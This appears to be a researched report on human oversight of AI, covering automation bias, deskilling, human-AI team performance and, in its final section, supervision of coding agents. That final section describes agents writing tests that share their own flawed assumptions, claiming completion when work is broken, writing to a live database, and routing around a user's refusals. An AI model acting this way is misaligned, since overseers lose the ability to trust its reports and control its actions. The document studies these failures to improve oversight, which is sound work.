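In a 2009 study, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power, and operators helped when something failed. The researchers expected operators to lose track of the plant. They looked for signs of this in performance scores, awareness measures, video, simulator logs and interviews. An expert observer also pressed a button whenever a crew seemed to have lost track. They found 17 probable cases, and 127 in which the operators had kept track. Experts then examined the 17 more closely and did not find the expected decline in performance.

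The other exploratory study, from 1998, used six realistic scenarios that two process experts and a nuclear engineer had sorted into high and low automation. Jamieson and Skraaning tried to confirm the sorting from records of what the automatic devices had done. They measured how many controllers, protective devices and automatic programs had been active, for how long, and how often operators had intervened manually. Different reasonable formulas gave such different answers that almost any classification of a scenario was possible. The head-scan tool's three levels have the same problem on a smaller scale.

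The remaining two studies, both from 2002, were controlled experiments on software that guides operators through written procedures. In the first, at a French simulator, more automation made routine work more efficient (p < 0.014) but had no effect on workload, awareness or the handling of failures. Most of the participants were engineers who worked alone and did not have to use the software, which might explain the lack of other effects.

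The second experiment used licensed crews and four degrees of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, report that situation awareness increased with automation, the opposite of the lumberjack prediction. The effect was large (a partial eta-squared of 0.30, meaning that automation accounted for 30% of the variation left after removing other known sources). Workload did not change, and neither did performance when something failed. In their own ratings, however, the crews reported more difficulty staying involved and poorer cooperation with the software as automation increased.

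Wickens and colleagues raised five objections to this experiment:

- The part that failed was a valve in the plant, while the procedure software went on working. An aid that helps people manage faults could well be useful in that situation.
- The awareness test asked operators which plant measurements were important. An operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open.
- Jamieson and Skraaning gave little weight to the crews' ratings, which fitted the lumberjack effect.
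- Eight crews may have been too few to reveal a difference in how they handled failures.
- The experiment had no measure of routine performance, so it could not compare routine work with failures.

Jamieson and Skraaning answered these points in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020) and kept to their sceptical conclusion.

The first objection matters most for AI oversight. In the hospital, the equivalent of the stuck valve would be a scanner that produced blurred images while the tool kept scoring them properly. Overseers usually worry that the tool will give a real bleed a low score, and the experiment tested nothing like that. Jamieson and Skraaning are still right that experiments on students cannot establish how professionals will respond. Other nuclear research does not resolve the matter. *Effects of Automation for Emergency Operating Procedures on Human Performance* (Qing, Liu and colleagues,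 2021) compared paper, electronic and computer-based procedures. Greater automation improved performance and reduced mental workload, but this time awareness fell.

Some practitioners have already stopped using levels. Jamieson and Skraaning quote a 2013 US aviation report on several airlines that had written rigid levels into their policies. Pilots can use the autopilot, automatic throttle and other features in many combinations that cannot be ranked on a single scale, so the airlines changed their policies to let pilots choose the combination that suited the situation. At a 2014 workshop on drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone had found levels useful, and nobody had.

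Levels and stages remain a convenient way for an analyst to record which parts of a decision a machine has taken over. The evidence is too mixed to infer from that record how well a particular radiologist would catch the tool's mistakes, so the hospital would have to test that directly.

### Interdependence analysis

Levels of automation describe how much the person and the machine each do. When Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw, Paul Feltovich and colleagues designed robots to work with people, they asked instead what each side needs from the other to do its part. They called their approach coactive design, and its main tool is interdependence analysis.

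Slides from the Florida research institute where they developed it, IHMC (2017), define interdependence as the complementary relationships that parties rely on to manage dependencies in joint activity. A dependency can be required, because one party cannot do the task alone, or opportunistic, because help would merely make the result better or more reliable. The analyst breaks the work into small tasks, asks who could perform each one and how well they could manage it alone, and then asks who else could help. For every dependency worth supporting, the analyst sets three requirements:

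- **Observability:** each party can see what it needs to know about the other's state and about the task.
- **Predictability:** each party can anticipate the other's actions well enough to plan around them.
- **Directability:** each party can influence what the other does.

These correspond closely to transparency, predictability and influence, the three parts of control. Interdependence analysis applies them task by task, and in both directions, since a machine may also need information or instructions from a person. A simple analysis of the head-scan tool might look like this:

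| Task | Dependency | Must be observable | Must be predictable | Must be directable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a bleed | Opportunistic: the radiologist can do it alone but may miss a small bleed | The tool's score and outline | Which kinds of bleed the tool tends to miss | The radiologist can reject a flag or an outline |
| Ordering the list | Required: nobody knows which scans are urgent until someone or something has examined them | Which scans moved up, and which came close to the cut-off | How long an unflagged scan will wait | The radiologist can move a scan up, and the hospital can change the cut-off |
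| Checking accuracy over time | Required: the tool cannot tell which of its own scores were wrong | Final diagnoses, matched with the tool's scores | Which changes, such as new scanners, could reduce accuracy | The safety officer can have the cut-off changed or the tool withdrawn |

The second row shows that the tool hides its scores. The levels would not show this, because the developer could display the scores without changing the tool's level of automation. An emergency doctor might also know that the patient whose bleed scored 0.8 was taking blood thinners. If the doctor could move that scan up the list, the missing flag would matter much less.

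The method's main weakness is its heavy reliance on the analyst's judgement. Two analysts might divide the work differently or disagree about whether a dependency is required. The finished table also gives no score, so it cannot show that one hospital's radiologists are more involved than another's. The table is most useful for identifying exactly which information or control a person lacked.

### Three formal types of involvement

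Human involvement can be defined mathematically without judging how well people perform. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) does this by treating the person as the "oracle" in an oracle machine, a theoretical computer that can pause during a calculation, put a question to an outside source (the oracle) and continue with the answer.

The scheme turns on what they call a real query. A question to the person is real only if different answers can lead the machine to different final outputs. A dialogue box that asks "Continue?" and proceeds to the same result whatever the person types is not a real query. Neither is an emergency stop, because stopping produces no output. Chiodo and colleagues use this idea to define three types of involvement, and illustrate them with software that helps a driver plan a route:

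- In *trivial monitoring*, the machine asks no real queries, and the person can only stop it. The driver enters a start and a destination, the software presents one route, and the driver takes it or ignores it.
- In *endpoint action*, the machine asks exactly one real query, and the person's answer is the final output. The software offers several routes, perhaps the fastest, the most fuel-efficient and one that passes petrol stations, and the driver picks one.
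- In *involved interaction*, the machine asks more than one real query, with no limit fixed in advance. The driver types "I want to visit my sibling", and the software asks when, with whom and with what luggage. It may end up suggesting a train, or a different day closer to the sibling's birthday.

Each type corresponds to an established idea in the theory of computation. Under trivial monitoring, the machine computes a total function, so the input alone determines the output. Endpoint action is a many-one reduction, in which the machine converts the original problem into a single question and adopts the answer. Involved interaction is a Turing reduction, in which the machine may consult the oracle repeatedly and use each answer in its next steps.

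A machine that asks one real query halfway through and then keeps calculating falls between the definitions as worded, because it neither stops at the person's answer nor asks more than one question. The comparison with Turing reductions suggests treating it as involved interaction.

Chiodo and colleagues favour involved interaction where safety matters. If the person is consulted only once, at the end, they must be able to finish the problem in a single step from what the machine has produced. If consulted along the way, the same person can help solve a wider range of problems, bring their values into the calculation and notice mistakes before they reach the output.

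Each real query makes the system less predictable by adding a fork to the possible course of the calculation. One yes-or-no question allows two paths, and ten allow up to 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Chiodo and colleagues equate predicting what a system will do with explaining what it has done, and argue that this creates a conflict between explaining a system and assigning legal responsibility for it. Equating the two seems too strong, because a complete log of the ten answers would identify which of the 1,024 paths a conversation took, even though nobody could have foreseen it.

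To classify the hospital's tool, an analyst must first decide what counts as the output. If the output is the order of the reading list, the tool computes it without input from the radiologist, which is trivial monitoring if the hospital can switch the tool off. If the output is the diagnosis, the radiologist completes the work the tool began, which is endpoint action. It would become involved interaction if the radiologist could mark a suspicious area, have the tool analyse it again at a finer scale, and repeat this until satisfied. The hospital's claim to have a radiologist "in the loop" could refer to any of these.

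The formal types describe what a person's answer could change, but not whether the person was in a position to give a good one. A radiologist with two seconds per scan and one with ten minutes would both count as performing an endpoint action. The lowest category can also be more valuable than its name suggests. Chiodo and colleagues acknowledge that a person who can only stop the machine may have a crucial safety role.

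### Three layers of oversight

All of these descriptions concentrate on the person working directly with the machine. They barely mention the senior radiologist and the clinical safety officer, although both can change what happens to patients. Gaube and colleagues include such people by separating a task layer from an oversight layer. The task layer contains the work itself: the scan, the tool, the radiologist who uses it and the hospital's procedures. The oversight layer contains the overseers, with their own software, time and rules. Gaube and colleagues divide the oversight layer further into at least three layers.

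In real-time oversight, an overseer can halt, change or override a single output before it does harm, as the radiologist does when rejecting a false flag. The radiologist therefore has a job in each layer during the same few minutes, and to provide for oversight, a hospital must allow time for it as well as for the diagnosis.

The people responsible for systemic oversight look for patterns across many cases. They can recalibrate or retrain the AI system, or change the staff's tasks and the organisation around them. Suppose ten radiologists share the hospital's scans equally, and new scanners raise the number of bleeds that the tool misses from 16 a month to 25. Each radiologist would then come across two or three unflagged bleeds a month instead of one or two, and would probably not notice the increase. The safety officer sees the total. That total typically varies by chance by about four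 in either direction, so a rise of nine is a good reason to investigate. The officer can then press for a lower cut-off before the following month.

Compliance oversight enforces regulations and contracts. In an example from Gaube and colleagues, a hospital compliance officer uses reports from patients to require that a model be retrained. The invented hospital has not given anyone this job. If its contract with the developer set a maximum rate of missed bleeds, someone would need to compare the safety officer's totals with that limit and have the authority to demand a correction. Otherwise, the hospital could know that the tool had deteriorated but have no one responsible for enforcing the contract.

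Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, and they describe three increasingly demanding ways to achieve this. People can take over when the AI system fails or reaches its limits. They can detect and override its errors. Most demandingly, they can reject its wrong outputs and trust its right ones so reliably that person and machine together do better than either would alone. A radiologist who rejected every flag would catch all the false alarms but would also lose the tool's help with the 84 bleeds it flags correctly.

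The layers also depend on one another for information. The safety officer can count missed bleeds only if radiologists record their final diagnoses in a form that the audit software can match with the tool's scores. If a radiologist finds an unflagged bleed and treats the patient without noting that the tool missed it, real-time oversight has worked for that patient, but the safety officer's count is one too low.

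## Testing whether a person can notice a fault and step in

The hospital's radiologist is allowed to open any scan and overrule any flag, but might still have missed the bleed that scored 0.8. To find out, an evaluator has to watch people work on cases where the right answer is already known. The evaluator also has to decide what an overseer needs in order to succeed.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

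In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. They argue that overseers are effective only if they have causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

**Causal power** is the ability to change the outcome. Someone who can only watch lacks it, and so does someone with a "pseudo-option", such as a stop button that doesn't work. To measure it, an evaluator can have the radiologist reject a flag, open an unflagged scan early and ask for a lower cut-off, then record whether each action changed anything for a patient and how long that took. The first two might take seconds, but the request for a lower cut-off would go through the hospital's managers and might take weeks, which is too late for anyone now in the queue.

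**Epistemic access** means knowing enough about the situation to recognise a risk and choose an action that reduces it. Gaube and colleagues divide the monitoring part of this into whether the information is available, whether the overseer notices it, and whether they interpret it correctly. The tool hides its scores, so the 0.8 was not available. A radiologist who had the image open but never looked at the bleed would have failed to notice it, and one who took it for a calcium deposit would have misinterpreted it. An evaluator could check for each failure separately with a copy of the screen, an eye tracker and a short interview. The hospital would need to know which failure occurred, because a better display would not help someone who mistakes bleeds for calcium.

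**Self-control** is the ability to decide on an action and carry it through. Severe lack of sleep can remove it, and so can the job itself. Sterz and colleagues give the example of overseeing a fleet of driverless vehicles, which may be so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders. An evaluator could record shift lengths and interruptions, and compare how many faults people catch in the first and last hours of a shift.

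**Fitting intentions** means wanting to reduce the risk while giving proper weight to other people's interests. A racist who oversees a university admissions system might have all the power, knowledge and self-control the job requires, but use them to overrule high rankings for people of colour. More ordinary conflicts arise when the overseer also has another job. A hospital that rewards radiologists for the number of scans they read gives them a reason to accept an AI tool's answer without checking it.

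Intentions are the hardest of the four to measure, because almost anyone will tell an evaluator that they want to do the job well. An evaluator can learn more from what the workplace rewards and what people do when the rules change. For example, the hospital could compare how often radiologists overrule the tool before and after it requires a written reason. Sterz and colleagues warn that accountability may make overseers more attentive, but may also lead those who doubt they could justify an override to let a wrong output stand.

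The way an organisation sets up the task can also reduce motivation. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave small groups of psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI system's grades for 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Participants often checked every answer in turn, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about approaches such as concentrating on borderline grades. The workshops didn't measure whether those approaches caught more errors.

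Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave open how much power or knowledge is enough, because a factory robot and an admissions system require different amounts. The evaluator therefore has to set a pass mark for each job, and should do so before seeing the results.

### Measuring awareness, workload and speed

The best-known test of epistemic access is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which the engineer Mica Endsley introduced in the late 1980s. It tests the three parts of situation awareness: perceiving what is going on, understanding it and anticipating what comes next.

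1. The evaluator works out what someone in the job needs to know and writes questions about it.
2. The person works in a realistic simulation.
3. At a moment the person cannot predict, the evaluator freezes the simulation and blanks the screens.
4. The person answers a few questions from memory, and the simulation resumes.
5. The evaluator compares the answers with the simulator's records.

In a simulated reading session, the evaluator might ask the radiologist how many unflagged scans are waiting (perception), whether the tool has been flagging more scans than usual (understanding), and how long the last scan in the queue will wait (anticipation). A radiologist who answers only the first question correctly has perceived the situation without understanding it or anticipating its consequences.

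SAGAT depends on memory, but people at work often don't need to remember what they can look up. A radiologist who doesn't know how many scans are waiting can glance at the list. Some researchers therefore leave the screens on and measure how quickly people answer. The results also depend on which questions are asked, an objection Wickens and colleagues raised to the nuclear control-room experiment. A person can also score perfectly on SAGAT without having any power to act.

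Workload ratings provide evidence about self-control, since an overloaded person may not be able to follow through on what they intend. The most widely used is the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX. After a task, people rate six things from 0 to 100: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and how poorly they think they performed. They then go through all 15 possible pairs of these and pick the one in each pair that contributed more to their workload. The number of times they pick an item becomes its weight:

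workload = sum of (weight × rating) ÷ 15

Suppose a radiologist rates mental demand at 80 (weight 5), time pressure at 70 (weight 4), effort at 60 (weight 3), frustration at 40 (weight 2), poor performance at 30 (weight 1), and physical demand at 10 (weight 0). Their workload score is the weighted average, 970 ÷ 15, or about 65. The score is most useful for comparing the same people under two arrangements, such as 40 and 60 scans a shift. A low score can mean either that the work is manageable or that the radiologist has stopped checking the tool's work.

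To measure speed, the evaluator records when a fault begins, when the person first shows signs of noticing it, when they act and when the action takes effect. The action must take effect before harm occurs. Suppose an unflagged scan waits three hours in the queue and the radiologist then finds the bleed in four minutes. A test that began when the radiologist opened the scan would leave out the three-hour wait.

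Average detection times can also mislead because they leave out the people who never notice the fault, who matter most. If 15 of 20 radiologists notice a fault and five never do, the average covers only the 15. It is better to report the share who noticed in time. Even then, noticing a fault quickly doesn't show whether the person did the right thing, and people in a test usually expect something to go wrong.

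### Planting errors

The most direct test for automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong, is to plant wrong suggestions and see what people do with them. Counting how often people agree with a wrong suggestion isn't enough, because they might have made the same mistake unaided. The evaluator should compare their accuracy on the same cases with and without the advice:

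effect of wrong advice = accuracy without advice − accuracy with wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025. The 44 participants, all physicians in Pakistan, had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered critically evaluating its output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Reviewers who did not know which group a physician was in then scored the physician's reasoning.

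Physicians who received error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those whose recommendations included planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the whole gap came from the three cases with faulty recommendations, the average loss on those cases was about 28 points. Using the chatbot was optional, and about 70% of participants in each group used it, according to NEJM Clinician.

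The trial had no group that worked without AI, so its 14-point difference combines the harm from bad advice with the absence of good advice. Even a physician who wisely ignored a faulty recommendation would have been at a disadvantage compared with one who received good advice. The result shows that the quality of the advice affected trained professionals, but not how much worse they did than they would have on their own.

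The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that found larger effects in radiology. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Wrong suggestions reduced the share of correct ratings from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

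Other studies report much smaller figures, partly because they divide by different totals. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, first without AI and then with it. They abandoned a correct judgement for wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. But the 560 include assessments in which the advice was right and so could not have misled them. Some experts might also have changed their minds on a second look even without AI advice.

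*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) allows both calculations. In its randomised trial, wrong AI predictions led pathologists into error in 12 of 5,264 readings, or 0.2%. The AI was wrong in 120 of the 5,264 readings, so it misled pathologists in 10% of the readings where it could have. The 0.2% is more relevant to a patient who wants to know the overall risk, and the 10% to a hospital that relies on pathologists to catch the AI's mistakes.

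Planted errors can be much more common than real ones. The AI in the same trial was wrong about 2% of the time, whereas the ChatGPT trial planted errors in half of the recommendations and the mammogram experiment in 30% of the later ones. People who meet so many errors may become suspicious. Sterz and colleagues note that automation bias is especially likely with a system that usually works well, because it is then reasonable to pay attention to something else. A realistic test of the hospital's radiologists would need rare errors, and therefore many scans.

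### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

The people in these experiments had learned their jobs before they worked with the machine. *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, considers what happens later. Researchers still cite it in discussions of AI.

Bainbridge described designers who regard human operators as unreliable and automate as much of their work as possible. The operators are left with the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate, which are likely to include the most difficult ones. They also have to watch the automatic system and take over if it fails. Vigilance experiments had already shown that even motivated people struggle to watch for rare events for more than about half an hour.

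Taking over from an automated system requires abilities that people maintain by doing the work. Manual skills deteriorate without use, and people recall knowledge more easily if they use it often. Operators who control a plant themselves also build up a picture of its current state, which someone who steps in suddenly doesn't have. Yet operators usually take over because something has gone wrong, which is when they need more skill than usual. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs a person, may require the greatest investment in training.

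The first operators of an automated plant have years of manual experience to draw on, but their successors may never acquire it. Gaube and colleagues see the same dilemma in AI, since using these systems may erode the expertise needed to oversee them.

Automation may still be the better choice even if Bainbridge's argument is correct. If a tool fails only once in ten years, a badly handled takeover may cause fewer deaths than ten years of unaided human error. Bainbridge also reasoned from general findings about memory and attention, and a hospital cannot use those to predict how much skill its doctors will lose or how soon.

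### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

Some of the first evidence from patients comes from Poland. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four centres that had introduced an AI tool for spotting polyps. The tool was on or off depending on the date of the examination. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived with those done without AI in the three months after. They measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

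That share fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The drop remained statistically significant after adjustment for patients' age and sex. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to AI help become less motivated and focused when working without it.

Other explanations are possible. Poland suspended its screening programme at the start of 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. Total examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors were busier and may have been seeing different kinds of patients. The two centres with the highest detection rates beforehand had the largest falls, which could partly be a return to normal after a lucky period. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed.

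A later Norwegian trial did not find the same decline. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before AI, with AI and after its removal. They counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
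|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the inexperienced doctors' improvement while using AI was statistically significant. Neither group was significantly better or worse afterwards than before. Some of the inexperienced doctors did few examinations in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a modest change.

Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI for their other patients, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. If both results are right, the Polish doctors may have kept their skill but lost a habit of attention that returns once the AI is permanently removed. The hospital would still have a problem on the day its head-scan tool breaks down, because its radiologists would have been using the tool the day before and might not have regained the habit.

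### Do people and AI do better together?

Even an overseer who sometimes accepts wrong advice may be worth having, if the person and the machine together do better than either would alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, looked for this kind of "synergy" in 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each had measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two combined. The meta-analysis expressed the differences as Hedges' g, which apart from a small correction for sample size is:

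g = (team's average score − comparison's average score) ÷ standard deviation

On average, teams of people and AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

The result depended heavily on which partner that was. When people were better than the AI, the team beat both (g = 0.46), and when the AI was better, the team fell short of it (g = −0.54). One set of experiments shows both patterns:

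| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

In nearly all of the experiments, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI and when to overrule it. This is a problem for oversight as AI improves, because overseers' judgement is least reliable on tasks where the AI outperforms them.

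The type of task also mattered. Teams did worse than the better partner alone when they had to choose between fixed options (g = −0.27), which is most of what oversight involves. They seemed to do better than that partner when they created something, such as a text or an image, but this could have been chance (g = 0.19).

The same researchers have since repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the data. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) included 420 papers, almost none of which were in the first analysis. Human-AI teams again outperformed people alone (g = 0.53) and again did worse than the better of the two partners working alone (g = −0.35, 95% confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18). The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few experimenters had tested the AI alone. The researchers checked the agents'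 work on only 30 papers for each stage.

*AI Consilium* (2026) summarises three randomised trials of physicians using language models that fit this pattern. In one, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning. In the other two, they did better with AI than with conventional resources, but not clearly better than the AI alone.

There are reasons to be cautious about generalizing from the average. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the 2024 analysis found no overall effect when it was restricted to studies from 2022 and 2023. Results also varied between experiments far more than chance would explain. And comparing a team with the better of two partners is slightly unfair to the team when the partners perform similarly, because the higher of two noisy scores tends to be inflated by chance.

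### Three aims that need different tests

Gaube and colleagues set several aims for oversight, including taking over from the AI, catching its errors, and having the person and the AI together do better than either would alone. These aims need different tests because an overseer can pass one test and fail another.

| Aim | What the evaluator does | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| Taking over | Switches the tool off without warning during a simulated session | Time until the person is working safely, and their accuracy without the tool |
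| Catching errors | Plants wrong outputs among right ones | Share of wrong outputs the person corrects, and share of right ones they overrule |
| Doing better together | Has the person alone, the tool alone and both together judge the same cases | The team's accuracy compared with the better of the two |

Suppose the hospital runs the last two tests on a typical month's 100 bleeds, of which the tool flags 84. The table gives the number of bleeds found:

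| Bleeds | Radiologist alone | Tool alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 84 that the tool flags | 77 | 84 | 82 |
| 16 that the tool misses | 12 | 0 | 8 |
| All 100 | 89 | 84 | 90 |

Together they find 90, more than either finds alone, which is an improvement if the radiologist wrongly diagnoses bleeding no more often than before. But the radiologist now catches only eight of the tool's 16 misses, and would have caught 12 of them without the tool. The total is still higher because the flags helped the radiologist find five other bleeds. That is a net gain of one bleed in 100, which could easily be chance. A hospital that wanted the best overall detection might be satisfied with this result, but it should not be if it had told its patients that a radiologist would catch the tool's mistakes.

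Neither result shows what would happen if the tool broke down. The figure of 89 might come from radiologists who had never used the tool, and after a year of seeing its flags they might find only 85 unaided. The hospital would need to measure their unaided accuracy before installing the tool and again later.

A loss of skill can make a tool look better if nobody measured performance before the tool was introduced. Before the AI arrived, doctors in the Polish centres found adenomas in 28.4% of examinations. Afterwards, over the same months, they found them in 25.3% of examinations with AI and 22.4% of those without it, so comparing only the later figures makes the AI look beneficial. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that this explains some of the gains in earlier randomised trials.

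### Can better design restore control?

Many of these failures have causes that a designer or manager could remove. A radiologist who lacks information could have a better display, one who is tired could work shorter shifts, and one who is out of practice could train. Sterz and colleagues list more than a dozen such factors. These changes would plausibly help, but trials support some better than others.

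**Training.** Sterz and colleagues cite research in which people who practised on a system's errors became better at spotting them later. Physicians in the ChatGPT trial were still susceptible to planted errors after a 20-hour course. Because all of them had taken the course, we can't tell whether they would have done worse without it.

Experience in the job itself seems to protect people from wrong AI advice. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with trainee radiologists, wrong AI advice reduced the share of correct decisions about breast-imaging patients from 84.0% to 67.3%. Diagnostic accuracy declined among the junior trainees but stayed stable among the advanced ones. This supports Bainbridge's recommendation to invest in practice and makes any loss of practice more worrying.

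**Explanations.** If the tool showed why it flagged a region, the radiologist might see when its reasons were bad. Jabbour and colleagues tested this in a randomised study with deliberately biased AI predictions. Clinicians were right 61.7% of the time with the biased predictions and 63.9% when these came with explanations, not a significant improvement, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*. According to the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, explanations sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. Simkute (2024), in *Reimagining explainability in expert contexts*, found that experts often ignore explanations because they consider them frustrating and unhelpful.

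The 2024 meta-analysis found no significant effect of explanations, but the 2026 one found that teams gained more over people alone when the AI gave explanations (p = 0.002). Explanations may help people use good advice without helping them reject bad advice. But the 2026 comparison was exploratory, and the experiments with explanations may have differed in other ways.

**Workload limits.** In *Stuck on Suggestions*, the pathology experts gave up correct judgements about 7% of the time both with and without time pressure, but their estimates were further from the truth when they had to hurry. More time might therefore make the resulting errors smaller without making them rarer. There were only 38 such cases, too few to test this pattern statistically.

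**Deliberate pauses.** A system can make people form their own opinion before it shows its output. Sterz and colleagues report that this partly reduces the influence of the system's answer, although people like such systems less. The evidence on timing is not decisive. In one of the trials that *AI Consilium* summarises, physicians improved on conventional resources whether the AI gave the first or second opinion. At the hospital, hiding the flag would also be pointless while a scan's place at the top of the list reveals it.

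**Warnings about particular outputs.** *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports one of the clearer successes. In this randomised trial, 72 physicians trained in using AI worked on six cases with ChatGPT-5.1, and in three of the cases its recommendations contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw the chatbot's general accuracy and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on ratings by three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). But they may simply have followed the traffic light, in which case the gain came more from a second automated check than from the physicians' own judgement. If all the models missed the same error, the light would be green and the physician would get no warning.

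**Feedback.** People can hardly learn when to trust a tool if they never find out whether they or the tool was right. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed the experiments from the 2024 meta-analysis and found that teams tended to do better when participants learned the outcomes. The evidence was weak, with a Bayes factor of 2.36, which means the data were a little over twice as likely if feedback had an effect as if it had none.

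**Dividing the work.** In the 2026 meta-analysis, teams did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task, compared with both people alone (p = 0.005) and the better partner (p = 0.031). This analysis was also exploratory. Dividing the work conflicts with the need for practice, since a radiologist who leaves one part to the tool will gradually get worse at checking that part.

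The hospital could limit that loss by having radiologists read a random tenth of the scans without the tool's help. The software would score these scans in the background and reveal any flag only after the radiologist had recorded a diagnosis. Radiologists would keep in practice and get immediate feedback, and the safety officer would have a regular measure of their unaided accuracy. But each month, about eight patients whose bleeds the tool would have moved to the top of the list would have to wait their turn.

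## Supervising AI agents that take many steps

A radiologist who checks the head-scan tool has one image and one flag to compare. An AI agent carries out many steps towards a goal, using tools such as a file editor or a web browser, without a person directing each step. The person who gives the agent a task usually also oversees it, so they are trying to catch its mistakes while finishing their own work. The agent records its steps faster than anyone can read them. An early mistake can also spread, because later steps build on it.

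Most of the evidence comes from programmers. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found that software engineering accounted for nearly half of the agent actions on the company's public API.

### One coding task, from instruction to report

Suppose the hospital's safety officer wants a monthly count of the bleeds the head-scan tool misses. A hospital programmer asks a coding agent to match the radiologists' final diagnoses with the tool's scores and list every bleed that scored below the cut-off.

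The instruction looks complete to the programmer. To spot what is missing, they would need to know what the agent will assume about details the instruction leaves out. For example, hospitals record different kinds of bleeding inside the skull under different diagnosis codes, and the instruction doesn't mention codes. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in mid-2025 and found that they had trouble judging how much detail an agent needed. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), 65% said they stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction, compared with 34% who did so because it was about to run a risky command.

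The agent replies with a plan. One step is "select scans with a diagnosis of bleeding", which is what the programmer wanted. To check this step properly, the programmer would need to see which diagnosis codes the agent will use. If the agent uses only the most common code, which covers nine of the month's 16 missed bleeds, the plan will still look right because it doesn't list the codes. Dhanorkar and colleagues found that developers tended to treat a plan as an accurate guide to what the agent would do.

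The agent then asks for permission to run `python3 prepare_data.py`. The programmer sees the command, but would need to know what the script changes and whether anyone can undo it. The agent wrote this script a minute ago to convert old diagnosis codes to a new format, and it will make the changes in the hospital's live database instead of a copy. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 290 reports of agents mishandling files, and weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the request showed a command without its effect on the files. (Some reports involved both.)

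If the programmer approves, the agent works for twenty minutes and hundreds of lines scroll past. The programmer would need to notice the line with the single diagnosis code and the line that writes to the live database. Most of the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed never set out to read such records, relying instead on indirect signs of trouble, such as an unusually long run. Refusing a request may not be effective either. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a programmer who turned down several requests, after which the agent stopped asking and continued with another approach. The programmer could not tell whether the new approach avoided what they had refused.

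Finally, the agent reports that the program is finished, all its tests pass and the tool missed nine bleeds last month. The tests pass because the agent wrote them using the same single code, so the programmer would need a check that doesn't depend on the agent's assumptions. *Building to the Test* (2026) warns that a passing score does not show that an agent built what the user requested if the agent could run the checker while it worked. Some developers nevertheless treat passing tests as proof that code is correct. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 41% of developers often saw agents claim to have finished when parts were missing or broken, and half said they sometimes approved code they did not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long.

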